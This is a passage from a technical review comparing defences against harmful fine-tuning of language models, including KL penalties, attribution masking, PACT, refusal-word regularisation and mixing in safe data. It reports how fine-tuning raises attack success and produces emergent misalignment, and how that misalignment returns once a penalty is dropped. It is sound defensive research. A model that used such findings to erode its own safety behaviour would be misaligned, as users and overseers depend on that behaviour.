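To test whether the penalty blocks legitimate learning, Kaczér and colleagues built a set of algebra problems in which the operators change meaning. In the simplest version, plus and times swap places, so 4 + 2 equals 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got between 30.0% and 37.7% of the answers right on the three versions with changed operators. With the penalty, it got 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. When the operators kept their usual meaning, the model did better with the penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 48.2%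 against 37.0%.

On a more realistic task, however, there was no sign that the KL penalty did any damage. The task was to answer reading questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The model answered none correctly before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 41.60%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.55%. The team later repeated the experiment with five random seeds for ordinary fine-tuning and two other defences, but not for the penalty, so its advantage of about three points rests on one run.

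The difference probably depends on how much probability the reference model already gives the tokens being taught. If training raises a token's probability from $q$ under the reference model to 1, the divergence at that position is $\log(1/q)$. This is 1.6 for a Faroese word that the reference model gave a probability of 0.2, and 13.8 for an "8" after "4 + 2 =" that it gave one chance in a million. A uniform penalty therefore mostly resists changes to confident predictions, and fairly few real tasks require changing predictions as confident as those in arithmetic. Learning a company's own codes or an unusual document format could require changes closer to that size. The operator experiment also reports only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have let the model learn.

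The strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model greatly affected accuracy when the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. It reached 87.7% with a penalty of 0.1 and 78.3% with 0.3, but fell below its starting point to 61.3% with a penalty of 1.

### When the penalty ends

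A penalty acts only while it is part of the training loss. Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returns after very little further training without it, as Kaczér and colleagues report. Soligo's team also found that broad misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment on one subject, and is a more stable solution. If so, a penalised model may be close to the broadly misaligned solution, and training will readily find it once the penalty is removed.

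In the two-parameter model, the harm parameter rises from 0.5 to 1 if we drop the penalty and keep training on the same data. Dropping a mask would also let the harm grow, so this doesn't clearly favour masking. Masud and Parvez tested their masked models straight after training, without further training on unmasked data.

Kaczér and colleagues prefer a third approach, mixing safe examples into the training data. They choose ordinary instruction-and-answer pairs that several misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, and leave out refusals because they had found that these made the model less coherent. Adding 5% of such data cut emergent misalignment to 0.79% on the legal data and 1.48% on the medical data, and left in-domain misalignment almost unchanged at 21.73% and 52.35%. Incoherent answers were more common than with the KL penalty (15.02% against 2.25% on the legal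 data), but less common than with no defence. The same amount of safe data worked less well on the 32B model, where 7.89% of answers were still misaligned on the medical data.

### Penalising only the first tokens

Some methods keep the idea of staying close to the reference model but apply it selectively. The early-token penalty that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 is the oldest of those considered here. It multiplies the ordinary gradient of each token by

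$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. At the start $r_t$ is 1 and so is the weight. As the token becomes more probable the weight shrinks, at a speed that depends on $\beta_t$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is 0.48 in first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that.

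*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* describes this method as a KL penalty on the first five tokens, but the weight never becomes negative, so nothing pulls the model back toward the reference model. The method works more like gradually masking the opening of the response, and it has much the same weaknesses as masking the first five tokens outright.

### Protecting refusal words

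PACT protects particular words instead of positions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the data-mining conference KDD, calls these words "safety tokens". They are entries in the model's vocabulary, such as "cannot", that the model might output at any position, whereas a flagged token in TOSS or TAME is a particular token in a particular training answer. The model still trains on every token of a dangerous answer, but PACT adds a penalty at each position that is meant to keep the refusal words as likely as before.

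To find the words, Wang and colleagues had a safety-trained Qwen model answer harmful requests and compared its next-token probabilities with those of its base model. They kept the 50 words with the largest average increase in probability over the base model. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. Raising the logits of all 50 words by 5 cut the base model's attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random words left it at 35.0%. Banning the 50 words raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model could still refuse without them.

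In the main tests, 10% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful. The table gives task accuracy and attack success on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Maths accuracy | Attack success | Film-review accuracy | Attack success | News accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.56 | 7.0 | 87.16 | 7.0 | 83.20 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 81.65 | 94.5 | 95.87 | 95.0 | 89.90 | 95.0 |
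| Early-token penalty | 55.95 | 80.0 | 92.32 | 45.5 | 89.30 | 45.5 |
| PACT | 80.89 | 29.5 | 92.78 | 20.5 | 89.10 | 13.5 |

PACT clearly did better than the early-token penalty, which prevented any gain in mathematics and still left the model unsafe. PACT lost three points of accuracy on film reviews.

On the news task, Wang and colleagues also compared PACT with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary, starting from that penalty and adding one component of PACT at a time.

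| Penalty | Accuracy | Attack success, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3 | 73.0 |
| Restricted to the 50 words | 88.5 | 69.0 |
| With more weight on the most important words | 89.2 | 51.5 |
| With a reference that doesn't see the prompt | 88.7 | 10.5 |
| With less of that reference later in the response | 89.1 | 13.5 |

Accuracy is nearly the same in every row, so the safety figures are easy to compare. Changing the reference model produced the largest gain. Restricting the penalty to 50 words, the idea that gives the paper its title, lowered attack success by only four points. The half-point steps in the results suggest that the test has 200 requests and, if so, a four-point difference is within the noise.

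This change addresses a weakness of any KL penalty on harmful text. At the tenth token of a bomb recipe, the reference model has read the request and nine tokens of the recipe, so it may itself predict more of the recipe. Staying close to its predictions there does very little to protect safety behaviour. PACT therefore also runs the reference model on the answer without the user's request and mixes the two sets of logits. The same correction could be added to a penalty over the whole vocabulary, but the table omits that combination. The table also gives only one result for the whole-vocabulary penalty, not a sweep over strengths, so it is weak evidence that PACT beats a well-tuned uniform penalty.

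PACT can also push the fine-tuned model away from the reference model, because the word weights apply only to the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gives "I" and "or" equal probability and "I" has three times the weight, the target becomes 0.75 for "I" and 0.25 for "or". The penalty then pushes the fine-tuned model towards "I" even when it still matches the reference model. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B ended up safer than it began, with attack success on HarmBench falling from 9.5% to 0%. It is also a reason to check for needless refusals, which task accuracy and attack success don't measure.

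Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, propose a simpler version, safety-token regularisation. They take words that are common in refusals ("I", "cannot" and "can't") and penalise the squared change in their logits at every position:

$$\lambda \sum_t \sum_k \big(z_{t,k} - z^{\text{ref}}_{t,k}\big)^2$$

Here $z_{t,k}$ is the logit of protected word $k$ at position $t$. This crude method works surprisingly well. Ordinary rank-32 LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 31.7%. Protecting "I" alone kept the rate at 0%, and protecting "cannot" alone gave 0.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 1.4% to 14.5% without protection and to 1.5% with either word protected. The penalty also worked on the wholly harmful PureBad data, where protecting "I" cut Llama-2's rate from 62.3% to 0%.

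In theory, a token's probability can fall sharply without incurring this penalty, because it depends on the token's logit relative to the others. If "I" has a logit of 5 and "Sure" has 2.8, "I" has a probability of 0.9. Raising "Sure" to 8 cuts that to 0.05, but the penalty is zero because the logit of "I" is still 5. Apparently this didn't happen much, perhaps because a change in the weights that raises the logit of "Sure" usually moves the logit of "I" as well.

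The method also seemed to help with ordinary tasks. At LoRA rank 32, average accuracy on eight commonsense tests was 67.5% with the penalty and 50.8% without it. At rank 16, where ordinary training was stable, the gap was only one point (67.8% against 66.8%). The penalty may therefore have helped at rank 32 only by stabilising training, which a uniform penalty might also do. Bach and Tran also chose larger values of $\lambda$ for riskier datasets, so a developer has to know roughly how risky the data is.

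### The missing comparison

No published test appears to compare attribution-guided masking with a tuned uniform KL penalty. Masud and Parvez didn't test such a penalty. In the TOSS paper, Li and colleagues argue that regularisation often restricts what a model can learn, but none of their baselines penalises departure from the reference model. Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences, but none of them was a mask.

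TAME and the KL penalty each removed more than 90% of the misalignment caused by bad medical advice, but the published results don't show which method would do better in the same setting. The larger of TAME's two reported models was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen trained for two epochs, while the KL result is for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained for one. The medical datasets, question formats and judges also differed.

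### A direct test

A fair test would train the same starting model on the same dataset with each method. The dataset should contain something worth learning, such as the clinic's discharge notes. A second dataset in a more familiar format would show whether the result depends on how much the task differs from what the reference model already does.

Each method also needs a sweep over its main setting. When Li and colleagues increased the share of tokens that TOSS masks, safety kept improving, but performance on ordinary instructions first rose and then fell. Comparing one mask with one penalty could therefore favour whichever happened to have the better setting. A reasonable plan would be:

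| Arm | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 1 |
| Attribution mask | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of tokens | 5 |
| Random mask that removes as much loss | The same five fractions | 5 |
| Uniform KL penalty | Strengths of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 | 5 |
| Hybrid | Three mask fractions with three penalty strengths | 9 |

With five random seeds, these 25 settings take 125 runs. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that 100 runs of 6,000 examples each, with a 7-billion-parameter model, take about 80 GPU-hours. The whole test might therefore need about 100 GPU-hours, plus time for the penalty's extra passes and for generating and judging answers. Checkpoints saved during the ordinary runs would also provide an early-stopping baseline without further training.

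The hybrid could mask the flagged tokens and apply the KL penalty only at those positions:

$$L = \sum_{t \notin M} \ell_t + \lambda \sum_{t \in M} D_t$$

where $M$ is the set of flagged tokens. This has the same general form as the method of Liu and colleagues, without their extra term for uncertainty, and STAR-DSS is a softer version that uses guardrail scores. Since different positions share weights, the penalty could also pull back some of the drift from harmful tokens that the mask missed.

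The developer should then compare safety at equal task performance. Suppose a mask gives 90% accuracy on the notes and an attack success rate of 12%. A weaker penalty gives 93% and 20%, and a stronger one gives 84% and 6%. The mask looks safer than the weaker penalty but less safe than the stronger one. A straight line between the two penalty results gives an attack success rate of about 15% at 90% accuracy, so the mask is slightly better in this case. The developer should choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

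The safety measures also need care because, as Domingues and colleagues warn, emergent-misalignment rates depend heavily on the judge and thresholds. When Kaczér and colleagues re-scored some of their answers with GPT-4o instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the absolute scores changed but the ranking of methods stayed the same. A direct test should therefore use at least two judges and report coherence and needless refusals. *An Emergent Mirage* traced a quick recovery largely to response length, so it would be sensible to match lengths as well if any arm adds new examples.

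Finally, each model should train a little longer on ordinary data with no mask and no penalty. If misalignment returns in the penalised models but not in the masked ones, that would be a strong reason to prefer masking, even if both kinds of model had looked equally safe before the extra training.

### Which method suits which case

Until someone runs such a test, the choice depends mostly on the task and on how well one can locate the harm.

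Masking looks best when the task requires unfamiliar behaviour and the harmful text is distinctive. In the discharge notes, a uniform penalty would make the new format harder to learn, along with the dangerous advice. If a guardrail or a pair of scoring models can find the advice, masking it still lets the model learn the format. The developer should keep training short, because harm from missed tokens can build up.

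A uniform penalty is the safer choice when the task is close to what the model already does and nobody can identify the dangerous tokens. Training a support assistant on new product facts in its usual style might be an example. The Faroese result suggests that a model can still learn new knowledge under such a penalty. The developer should start with a weak penalty and strengthen it until measured safety stops improving or task performance starts to fall.

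For a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, mixing in selected safe examples is the best-supported method so far, at least against emergent misalignment. The company can select those examples once and reuse them for every customer. The model still learns most of what it would from the customer's data, including any narrow bad behaviour.

Protecting refusal words makes sense when ordinary data weakens refusals. Bach and Tran's results on Alpaca are much stronger than TOSS's on benign data, although the measures differ. PACT offers less evidence here because ordinary fine-tuning on the clean news data raised HarmBench attack success only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so there was almost no loss of safety to prevent. There is also little reason to expect that protecting refusal words would prevent emergent misalignment, which appears on innocent questions where a good answer wouldn't begin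 "I cannot".

For responses that mix sound and dangerous passages, the hybrid is probably worth trying first. The mask stops the model from imitating the dangerous passage, the penalty limits how far the model drifts from the reference there, and the sound text still trains the model at full strength.
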